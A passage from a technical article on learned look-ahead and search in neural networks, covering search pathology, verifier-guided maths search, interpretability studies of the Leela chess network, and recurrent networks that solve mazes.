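| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

Both shares approach two-thirds. Most positions deep in the tree follow mistakes a good player would not make, so they contain little information about the first move. A minimax search with the same perfect evaluator would avoid this problem because it assumes best play instead of averaging. But with the imperfect evaluator, minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

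The proof requires an extremely high exploration constant c, at least about 330 for a search of 100 positions. Pathology appeared in the experiments at much lower values, but only in artificial games, and UCT showed few signs of it in Pearl's grid-splitting game. AlphaZero's policy prior should make the problem less likely because it directs most visits to plausible moves, but Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test a search with a learned policy.

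### Finding a path without an opponent

Looking further ahead can make choices worse even without an opponent. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko studied an agent crossing maps from a commercial computer game. The agent looked d moves ahead, estimated the remaining distance from each state at the edge of the searched area, and walked to the most promising one. It then searched again, correcting its estimates as it went.

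In 92.8% of 1,000 problems, at least one increase in look-ahead depth between 1 and 10 made the path longer. This criterion is lenient because any of nine increases could lengthen the path. Of the individual states tested, only 3.9% had an optimal choice at one depth and a worse choice at the next.

Most of the difference came from how many moves the agent made between searches. An agent with a search depth of 10 made ten moves before searching again, while an agent with a depth of 1 searched after every move. When all agents searched after every move, the share of pathological problems fell to 39.8%. Kiesel, Burns and Ruml (2015), in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search*, found something similar in a platform game, where an agent that replanned after each action generally reached its goal sooner than one that committed to several actions. The shallow agents on Luštrek and Bulitko's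 maps also returned to the same places more often, so they benefited more from their corrected estimates.

Another cause was that the estimates ignored obstacles, so they were never longer than the true distance and often much shorter. The agent chose the state with the lowest total, which favoured states whose estimates were especially wrong, and a deeper search gave it more such states to choose from. With estimates that were too long by the same amount, the share of pathological problems fell only to 86.2%, and severe cases became more common, but the paths were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter. Luštrek and Bulitko computed these pessimistic estimates from the true distances, which a real agent would not have.

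### How search finds the evaluator's mistakes

The same selection effect occurs with any evaluator that makes errors. Suppose a search compares one good option, worth 1, with many poor options, worth 0. The evaluator scores the good option correctly, but its scores for the poor ones have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each poor option then has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 1. The search picks the good option 79% of the time when there are 10 poor options, but only 10% of the time when there are 100.

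The evaluator is equally accurate in both cases, but the wider search gives it more options to overrate, so an overrated option is more likely to be chosen. The harm in this example depends on the evaluator being less reliable for some options than for others. That is likely when a search reaches states that were uncommon in training, which is how Hamrick and colleagues explained the collapse of MuZero's performance under breadth-first search.

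Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested guided search on maths problems using language models with 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model proposed several continuations for its partial solutions, and a learned evaluator, called a verifier, chose which to keep. They compared this with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions without guidance, by measuring the share of problems for which each method produced at least one correct solution.

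On a set of school maths problems, search with a verifier that scored individual steps was more than 20 percentage points ahead at one solution per problem. It was behind at 16 solutions, and about 5 points behind at 32. On harder competition problems, search with a verifier that estimated the chance of eventual success was about 20 points behind at 32 solutions. The gap was even wider for difficulty levels absent from training.

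Search's success rate still rose with the number of solutions, only more slowly. The measure also favours sampling, because it doesn't test whether the correct solution can be picked from the 32. A second experiment is closer to the example with poor options. Yu and colleagues kept eight partial solutions at each step but had the model propose more candidates for those places. Performance did not improve, and in some cases it fell. In 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by the success-estimating verifier, there was a step at which the model proposed at least one workable partial solution but the verifier rejected every workable one.

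Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, cite a 2026 result by Dalal and colleagues that picking the maximum of noisy scores leads to overestimation, so a wider search can reduce accuracy. They also note that a verifier that judges one step at a time can give a high score to a step that merely restates the problem, because the step is correct even though it brings the solution no closer. Their method accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on two scores, one for the step's correctness and one for the chance of eventual success, and then takes a majority vote over several solutions. It was more accurate on average than the search methods they compared it with, which suggests that a flawed verifier is more useful when it influences the choice without fully deciding it.

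### What this implies for look-ahead inside a network

None of these studies examined look-ahead inside a network's layers, so what follows is inference.

A feedforward network that works through moves in order has a horizon, because its fixed number of layers limits how far ahead it can look. It cannot search further when a position is not yet quiet, so, like the early chess programs, it could prefer a move that only pushes a loss beyond its horizon. Training should teach it to recognise common delaying tricks by their pattern, but unfamiliar ones could still mislead it. A recurrent network could run for longer, but the extra steps help only if its estimates remain reliable.

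Harmful look-ahead should be rare in familiar situations. Training adjusts the whole network according to its output, so it can reduce the influence of look-ahead where look-ahead makes the output worse. The network can also evaluate the current position directly, alongside its look-ahead, and learn which result to rely on, much as Zuckerman and colleagues' program does. In unfamiliar situations, that learned balance may be wrong. Harm would also be less likely if the network compared only two or three plausible moves instead of hundreds, because its evaluator would have fewer chances to overrate a bad one.

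If a network chooses better moves in some positions after researchers disable its look-ahead, the look-ahead may have been real but misleading in those positions. This differs from the cases in Leela where learned preferences override a correct line. Greater depth also doesn't show that a network is better at reaching a goal unless its evaluator is accurate for the states the look-ahead reaches.

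## Look-ahead inside the Leela chess network

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied chooses a move in a single forward pass, without the tree search normally used with it. It still plays well. A bot running a slightly smaller version without search is rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The network learned by imitating the results of searches, so it may have learned to do some of the searching itself, or only to recognise the moves that a search tends to choose.

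### One token per square

The network is a transformer, like a language model, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. At the start, the list encodes what stands on the square and which other squares a piece could reach from it in one move. The network therefore has part of chess's transition model, the geometry of the moves, without having to learn it.

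Squares exchange information through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head computes a table of 64 × 64 weights. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight with which square i reads from square j is

w(i, j) = softmax over j of (q(i) · k(j) + b(i, j)).

Here the query q(i) and the key k(j) are short lists of numbers computed from the activations of the two squares. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The term b(i, j) is an extra score that Leela computes from the whole board. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes the current form of this architecture, explains why chess needs such a term. In a rival design, attention was weakest between opposite corners, although a bishop can move between them in one turn.

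After the last layer, the network scores each possible move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Any information the network has computed about a knight move to g6 must therefore end up on one of those two squares to affect the move's score. Jenner and colleagues based their experiments on the guess that Leela also stores information about future moves on the squares involved in them.

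### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

A strong player can judge many positions without calculating, so the researchers looked for positions where simple judgement fails. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. They tested these on a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million, and discarded any puzzle where the weak network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%.

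Leela had to give each of those moves a probability of at least 50%, because when it fails a puzzle, it may be following any of many wrong lines, and nobody knows which one to look for. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was obvious and there was only one line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

Activation patching also requires an altered version of each position. A program tried several hundred small changes per puzzle, such as adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's probability for it. Of these, it chose the one that altered the weak network's output least. This excludes crude changes, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the landing square.

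The knight sacrifice from the first section is one of these puzzles. White plays knight to g6, a pawn takes the knight, and the rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. In the altered version, h6 is occupied, which blocks the rook's check from h4 to the king on h8, so White has given up the knight for nothing.

### Following the knight sacrifice through the network

Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much less Leela favoured the knight move. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the inputs differ only on that square. In the late layers, g6 had the largest effect, also as expected, because Leela computes the knight move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, an empty square where the rook will land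 two moves later.

The same happens across the whole set of puzzles. The researchers measured effects in log odds, which for a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered squares and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%.

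Some part of the network must carry the information from h4 to g6. The researchers patched each of its 360 attention heads in turn, and L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12, with layers numbered from 0 to 14) stood out. In the knight puzzle, the relevant weight in this head sets how much g6 draws on h4. The corresponding weight was the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of the puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing all of the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so this head can be only part of the mechanism.

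Other heads seem to compute the effects of a future move. In 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, the attention weights follow the way that piece moves. A rook on h4 would attack along the h-file, and rook heads could supply that information before any rook is there. One test of this used puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, it blocked information flowing from the landing square to every square except the one the piece comes from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

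The last experiment was a probe modelled on L12H12. Given the first move's landing square, t, it gives every square y the score

(U h(y)) · (V h(t)),

where h(y) is the square's list of activations, and U and V are matrices fitted to 70% of the puzzles. In the knight puzzle t is g6, and the probe should give h4 the highest score. A second probe then starts from h4 and looks for d4, where the rook comes from. On the remaining 30% of puzzles, the first probe found the third move's landing square 92% of the time from the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the experiments on 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same criteria, and its probe reached 90%.

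The patching and ablation results are needed to show that Leela uses this information. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction the probe reads often makes Leela play worse, but so do random changes to the activations. The team also had not made Leela play a different move by adding a direction from the probe. The probe therefore has not met Taufeeque and colleagues' stricter test for a plan representation, which requires that editing the activations change the plan to match.

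### How the position changes the depth

The filters favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that has just moved. When the two squares differ, all the effects are weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 together, which suggests that the head is doing something else in those puzzles.

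Diogo Cruz examines this difference in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*. He labels each puzzle by its landing squares in order, giving each new square a new number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. A puzzle with three different landing squares is a 123. Patching L12H12 has a strong effect in 112 puzzles, particularly those that end in checkmate. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect when patched. Another head, L12H17, carries similar information in some five-move lines, mostly those without a checkmate.

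To measure how far ahead the network looks, Cruz used the longer lines in the existing set and added about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines. Because few puzzles are that long, he relaxed the filters and accepted puzzles where the weak network gave the first move a probability of up to 20%. Patching the fifth move's landing square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent's first two replies each capture the piece that has just moved, but almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to.

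The move being chosen counts as the first, so the seventh is three of Leela's own turns later. For the seventh move, patching has a small effect, and the probe does only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The probe can also find the opponent's moves, although patching their landing squares has no distinct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move worse.

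The attention head L12H12 appears to respond to the same pattern of captures at different depths. If the opponent takes the piece that has just moved and Leela's next move lands on a different square, the head tends to carry information back from that next move, whether from move 3 to move 1, 5 to 3 or 7 to 5. There are exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, but the regularity suggests a reusable component rather than separate memorised rules for each combination. A general search, however, would depend less on which squares the captures happen on.

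### One good line or several

All of this concerns a single line of play. If that line fails, Leela might fall back on a safe move chosen by rule of thumb. Jenner and colleagues strongly suspect that it sometimes compares several lines instead, but their experiments did not test this.

Cruz used puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30% each. Leela also had to give the next two moves in each line a probability of at least 70%. One line had to be the puzzle's solution, and the solution could not end in checkmate. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares so that patching could separate their effects. These and a few other conditions reduced about four million puzzles to 609.

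Patching the landing square of the first move in line B made Leela more likely to choose line A, and vice versa. Patching the landing square of the third move in line B also often made Leela more likely to choose A. Attention head L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first separately within each line.

This is good evidence that Leela represents two futures at once. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. Leela may compare them only in the last step, when it picks the move with the highest score. That could still count as a small search if each score reflects an evaluation of where the line leads, but the experiment cannot distinguish such a score from one that reflects how well the position matches a known pattern. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111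 puzzles in each group that Cruz plots.

Jenner described a more direct test to Filan. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack, Leela's estimate of its winning chances stayed high when one of them was disrupted, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the separate effects combined. An evaluator that takes the better of two lines would behave this way, but the team never found enough suitable puzzles for a proper experiment.

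In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer and larger Leela network. They trained replacement layers that break its computation into many small units, called features, and removed features to find the 100 with the most influence on each move. For the two most likely moves in a position, only about 7% of the features in either set were in both. In positions where Leela clearly preferred one move, features also affected features in the same set far more than features in the other set.

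Lin and colleagues interpret this as parallel reasoning about different moves. Some separation is expected anyway, because Leela scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends, and the overlap rises to 13.7% when both moves start from the same square. The study therefore supports the view that Leela considers several moves at once, but doesn't show that it works out what would follow each one. In one example, the researchers also found the look-ahead that Jenner's team had reported, which is some evidence that it isn't limited to the older network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which trains BT4 further, assumes that interpretability findings from the older network apply to this whole family.

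### The case for pattern recognition

These experiments don't show how Leela predicts that the rook will deliver mate on h4. In the online discussion with Jenner and colleagues, the commenter who proposed the rule of thumb for the knight sacrifice argues that a network with enough detailed patterns would produce the same results. Such a pattern can span several moves without the network working through them.

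Suppose Leela has a detector for this sacrifice. To be reliable, the detector must check that a rook can reach h4 and that Black can't guard the square or block the file. If it stores the result on h4, patching h4 will destroy it. The result has to reach g6 to affect the knight move's score, so removing the weight between h4 and g6 will disable the detector. Rook heads would help it check which squares a rook attacks. The probe would also succeed, because the activations would mark h4 as the square the pattern depends on. A network that gets these positions right must contain this information somewhere, whether it came from calculation or from many similar examples.

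The selected puzzles may still be solvable by pattern recognition without look-ahead. The weak network has about 1/280 as many parameters as Leela, so it can store far fewer patterns. A puzzle it fails may require look-ahead or just knowledge of a rarer pattern. The filters also select positions where the right first move leads to one obvious reply and one best follow-up, so a detector for the whole combination would encode the third move along with the first.

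The critic later tested Leela on composed chess problems, which tend to have unusual positions and surprising solutions. Leela found the winning move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems that had exactly one. It solved longer mates more often than short ones, though longer mates should have been harder if it were calculating. Its estimated chance of winning was around 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and around 30% for those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to about zero, even in problems where Leela chose the winning move.

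A network that had calculated all the way to mate should have been more confident. Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, without seeing why it worked. He tried to exclude such cases from his own dataset by dropping puzzles that the weak network also gets right. His reply is fair for the selected puzzles, but it also implies that Leela's look-ahead often fails in unfamiliar positions. The critic accepted that the results are consistent with a network that relies mostly on patterns and is occasionally helped by look-ahead.

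Two other observations support the critic. Cruz wanted puzzles with two different first moves that each force mate on the third move, found none in the Lichess collection, and made some by hand. Leela sometimes chose neither move, even in fairly simple positions. Lin and colleagues describe a position where BT4 could give checkmate immediately but gave that move a probability of only 28.8%. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the probability to 91.7%, but the pawn would make no difference to a procedure that made the move and checked for mate.

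The attention heads that matter in the knight sacrifice also matter in a wide range of other positions. Jenner and colleagues consider this their best evidence that the network has learned something more general than stored patterns. Cruz strengthens this evidence by finding that one attention head, L12H12, plays a similar role at different depths, but he says he cannot tell whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

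The critic proposed an experiment to distinguish look-ahead from pattern matching. A researcher would train a network to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but omit one type of mating attack from the mate-prediction examples. A network that looks ahead could still predict those mates by following the moves it knows how to choose, while one that relies on patterns could not, because it would never have seen that attack labelled as a mate. Jenner expects the network to succeed if the omitted type is narrow, but is unsure about broad types, such as all mates on the back rank. Nobody has reported running this test on Leela.

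Both men would probably put Leela somewhere between a table of memorised positions and a general search. The evidence fits that description because Leela has reusable parts for relating a future move to the present one, but how well they work depends on familiar features of the position.

### Which of the four questions have answers

Of the four questions in the first section, the question of what Leela represents has the clearest answer. Its activations encode where its own next pieces will land and, less directly, where the opponent's will. Nobody has shown that it represents the whole board position that would result from those moves. Jenner and colleagues considered probing for future boards at the start of their project, but a simple probe could easily miss a board that Leela encodes in an unexpected form.

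How far ahead the Leela network looks is known only for particular kinds of position. The evidence that it looks ahead is strong for the third move in sacrifices, good for the fifth in some lines, and weak for the seventh.

Researchers have only partly settled whether Leela compares alternatives. It can represent two lines at once and choose between their first moves, but it may not evaluate the positions they lead to. Even if it does compare alternatives, Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective, which Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to have.

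The future moves affect the output in many of the selected puzzles, since interfering with them changes Leela's choice. Their influence elsewhere is uncertain. Jenner and colleagues found the same mechanisms much less often in random positions, where Leela makes many of the good decisions that win games. Jenner told Filan he guesses that some look-ahead always runs but often makes no difference because heuristics have already found the move. The selected puzzles also leave out every position that Leela gets wrong, including those where it works out the winning line but plays something else.

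## Chess positions where learned preferences override the look-ahead

Leela gets some puzzles wrong even though one of its earlier layers ranks the winning move first. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) noticed this in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* while tracking how Leela's choice of move changes from layer to layer. Their revised version of the paper, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examines why Leela drops the right move.

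### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to get move scores from layers before the last. They set the output of every later attention and feed-forward step to zero, kept the rescaling that Leela applies after each step, and passed the result to the usual move-scoring part of the network. This requires no training. A decoder trained to reproduce the final output, such as the tuned lens, would tend to hide disagreements between early and late layers.

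The researchers then had the layers play chess against each other, with 400 games per pair and each layer always playing its top-ranked move. On the Elo scale used below, a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Moves read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
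| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Layers 6 to 11 together add only 124 points, while the last three layers add 1,151. Bots playing each layer's moves on Lichess showed a similar pattern. The middle layers may still do necessary work that the move-scoring part cannot yet use. The larger gain begins at layer 12, which contains the look-ahead head L12H12.

Playing strength rises fairly steadily across the layers, but the ranking of moves in a single position does not settle as steadily. In one puzzle that Leela solves, a knight sacrifice first becomes the top-ranked move at layer 6. It ranks below a queen check at layers 9 and 10 and below a rook move at layer 12, then ends with a probability of 87.5%.

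### Puzzles that Leela solves and then forgets

A forgotten puzzle is one where the winning move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched the Lichess puzzles for them, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give every later move in the solution a probability above 50% once the first move had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

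In one of them, Black can force checkmate, starting with a queen capture on f1. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8, which Stockfish scores as almost five pawns worse than equality for Black. The probabilities of the two moves change as follows:

| Layer | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

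This swap of a forcing move for a quiet one is typical. The solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, and Leela replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3%.

A puzzle can count as forgotten even if the earlier layer did not find the winning move by look-ahead. The capture on f1 already ranks first after layer 0, probably because the early layers rank captures highly in general. The winning move is still first at layer 13 in only 44% of forgotten puzzles, and in the rest it drops from first place before the last layer begins. The 8,648 forgotten puzzles are therefore cases where the winning move ranked first at some layer and later lost that rank. Further tests are needed to show that look-ahead produced the earlier ranking.

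### Look-ahead in the puzzles Leela gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues used these puzzles to repeat the patching, ablation and probing experiments by Jenner's team. The correct move ends with a low probability, but an intervention can still lower it, so the move's log odds remain a usable measure of the intervention's effect.

Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. To test each puzzle for look-ahead, the researchers compared this effect with the effects of patching random squares. It exceeded the 95th percentile of those effects in 85.9% of the 5,597 suitable puzzles. A probe found the third move's landing square up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

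In the example, removing the single weight in L12H12 that links the third move's landing square to that of the first move reduced the probability of the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore still supporting the right move in the final output, but too weakly to make it the network's top choice.

Removing weights can test whether look-ahead had put the right move first. In the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move was first at layer 13, removing the single weight dropped the move from first place in 29.9% of cases, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights did so in 9.8%. Also removing a matching weight in a second head raised the first figure to 44.4%.

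These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes through the network. They support the claim that Leela often looks ahead correctly and then plays a different move. They do not show how many of the remaining solutions came from look-ahead and how many from a preference for captures and checks.

### The shift towards safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used terms from the handcrafted evaluator in Stockfish 8, such as the safety of one's own king. Let c(s) be the score of position s on one of these terms, T(s, a) the position after move a, and p(a) the probability a layer gives that move. The layer's preference for the term is

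Σ p(a) · [c(T(s, a)) − c(s)],

summed over all legal moves. Suppose an attacking move lowers the safety of one's own king by 0.4 and a quiet move raises it by 0.2. A layer that gives the attack 70% and the quiet move 30% has a preference of −0.22. If a later layer swaps the two probabilities, its preference is +0.02.

The researchers averaged these preferences over 10,000 positions from ordinary computer chess games. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

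They attribute most of the override to the last layer's feed-forward step, which also has a far larger output than any earlier one. A feed-forward step processes each square separately and cannot bring in new information from other squares, so at this point Leela is reweighing information it already has. The location varies between puzzles. In the example with the capture on f1, much of the fall happens one layer earlier.

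### Steering against safety

A late shift towards safe moves might accompany the errors without causing them. The researchers tested this by adding a chosen direction to the network's activations while it ran, a technique called steering.

For each term and layer, the researchers calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the final output's preference for that term. They averaged the direction of this change over all squares and 10,000 positions from ordinary games. They then scaled the average to a chosen fraction of the layer's typical activation size, added it to or subtracted it from the activations at all 64 squares, and ran the remaining layers as usual.

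The best setting shifted the activations after layer 13 by half their typical size, which made Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4% on those not used to choose the size of the shift. Over the whole set, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before, about 1.5% of its earlier successes.

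With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the separate collection, excluding the few also in the general set. Random directions helped much less in the general set, so the improvement does not come merely from disturbing the network.

Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. In those cases it cannot have restored a move that an earlier layer had ranked first, and it may instead have favoured attacking moves, which often solve puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues examined a version of this objection by measuring how closely each Stockfish term tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that track these types more closely tended to steer better, but three of the four safety terms steered better than this relationship predicts, and the fourth, the safety of Leela's own king, did only slightly better than predicted.

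A second experiment gives more persuasive evidence of where the override happens. Steering towards attacking the opponent's king at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. The probability of the right move stayed close to its unsteered value through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds came in the last layer. The early change therefore mostly weakened the late override, and didn't make the solution much stronger in the layers before it. Steering at layer 2 also caused more regressions, 186 compared with 129.

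### Did training ask for the safe move?

If the tree search that Leela's policy learns to imitate chose safe moves in these positions, the fault would lie in the training objective.

Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings from the run that produced Leela's training data. The search gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits and ranked it first in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the moves read from layer 13 matched the search better than Leela's final output did.

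The researchers think these positions probably never came up in training. If they had, the training objective would have pushed Leela towards the solution. However, the test used the finished network to guide the search, and a weaker network during training might have set worse targets. A preference for safety that lowers the error on ordinary positions seems to have carried over to positions where it is wrong.

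The search succeeds because Leela's evaluator is much more accurate after the winning move. In forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the solving player's chance of winning is 21.6% before that move and 75.6% after it. The first figure is close to 23.0%, the average of the evaluator's estimates after each possible move, weighted by how likely Leela is to play it. The evaluator's output is thus consistent with the policy's, and neither reflects the winning line, even if the look-ahead has found it.

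### What the last layer costs the full engine

The last layer does harm in forgotten puzzles but is very useful elsewhere, and it adds 598 Elo points. To compare the two effects, the researchers ran the full engine with the policy from either layer 13 or layer 14, keeping the same evaluator. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the right first move. With a budget of one position, the engine plays the policy's first choice without searching further.

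| Positions searched | Forgotten, layer 13 | Forgotten, layer 14 | Solved, layer 13 | Solved, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.7% | 0% | 76.7% | 100% |
| 8 | 75.3% | 53.7% | 98.6% | 99.98% |
| 32 | 86.4% | 78.3% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 128 | 94.8% | 92.0% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 2,048 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.99% | 100% |

The 0% and 100% in the first row follow from how the researchers sorted the puzzles. The later rows show that search overcomes the last layer's mistakes but needs more positions to do so, because AlphaZero's selection formula delays exploring moves with a low prior. On the solved puzzles, the last layer helps mainly when there is almost no search.

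When a network is used without an outer search, nothing corrects such a mistake. Sandmann and colleagues cite related findings in language models. When the prompt included false examples, researchers could read a correct answer from a middle layer, but late layers replaced it.

### How far the explanation reaches

Leela networks of other sizes also solve some positions in an earlier layer but not at the output, though the steering and ablation results come from only one network. Lin and colleagues offer some independent support from a single position, where BT4, a newer network, shows a similar failure and does not clearly favour a checkmate in one. They trace this to features that give too much weight to defence connected with the pawn on g2 and so favour a more cautious move.

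The researchers defined "safety" using Stockfish's handcrafted terms, which score the position after one move and may not match anything Leela represents. They also chose to group threats and king safety together. They have shown that pushing against these terms changes the output, but not how the last layers compute a preference for safe moves.

Puzzles are also a biased sample because each has a known winning move, often a sacrifice that would lose in most similar positions. In an ordinary game, a network that cannot fully check a sacrifice may be right to avoid it. The solve rates therefore do not show that the steered network would win more games.

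Within these limits, the forgotten puzzles show that the result of look-ahead sometimes doesn't decide Leela's output, which was the fourth question in the first section. This happens because a network that combines look-ahead with heuristics also has to weigh them against each other, and Leela learned that weighting from ordinary games. A researcher who found the look-ahead in the example would wrongly predict the capture on f1 unless they also measured how strongly the late layers favour the queen's retreat.

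## Recurrent networks that solve mazes by repeating a local rule

Unlike Leela, a recurrent network can work longer on a harder problem by applying its weights more times. Each application can be very simple. In a maze, a rule that uses only neighbouring squares can find a route from one side to the other if the network repeats it enough times.

### One square per sweep

Value iteration is the standard example of repeating a local rule. It applies the backup from the section on game engines to every state at once, then repeats the sweep. In the maze below, an agent can move between open squares that share an edge.

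| Start | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | wall | E | wall | F |
| I | H | G | wall | Goal |

The goal has a value of 1, and all other squares start at 0. One sweep gives every open square s except the goal the new value

V(s) = 0.9 · max over open neighbours n of V(n),

where 0.9 is the discount factor and the values on the right come from the previous sweep. The first six sweeps produce these values:

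| Sweep | F | D | C | B | A and E | Start and G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 |

Information about the goal travels one square per sweep. After two sweeps, all three neighbours of B still have a value of 0, so an agent at B has no reason to prefer any of them. After three sweeps, C has a value of 0.729 and the agent can choose correctly. After k sweeps, each square has the value that a search k moves deep would give it, so the number of sweeps sets the depth of the look-ahead. No sweep builds a search tree, however, because each square reuses its neighbours' results.

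Convolutional networks suit local rules because each layer computes new activations for every point of an image from the activations around that point, using the same weights everywhere. A recurrent convolutional network can repeat such a rule as often as a maze requires, and the same weights work for mazes of any size.

### A network trained on small mazes

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on easy problems and ran the networks for longer on harder ones. Networks of this type trained on mazes of 9×9 squares could solve mazes of 13×13, but running them for much longer tended to ruin their answers. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this failure overthinking and made two changes to prevent it.

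One change, called recall, gives the network a fresh copy of the maze at every iteration, so it always has the original problem to work from. The other is a training method that stops the network from relying on the number of iterations. The training program runs the network for a random number of iterations, n, and treats the result as a new starting point. It then runs the network for another random number of iterations, k, with n + k at most 30, and scores the output. It uses the score to adjust the weights only through the last k iterations. The network therefore has to improve whatever partial solution it receives, and its answer should be usable after whichever iteration it stops.

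For mazes, Bansal and colleagues gave this score a weight of only 0.01 and the ordinary score after 30 iterations a weight of 0.99. Even so, after training on 9×9 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes, compared with 83% for networks with recall alone and 0% for networks without recall. The best networks also solved 74% of 201×201 mazes, and one 801×801 maze after 20,000 iterations.

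The network also adjusts when the problem changes. Bansal and colleagues ran it on a maze for 50 iterations and then moved the end point two steps closer to the start. It corrected its route within a few iterations. When they replaced its activations with those from a different maze, it returned to the correct solution in nearly all cases. So it must be computing a route from the current maze rather than running through a fixed sequence of steps.

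### Dead-end filling

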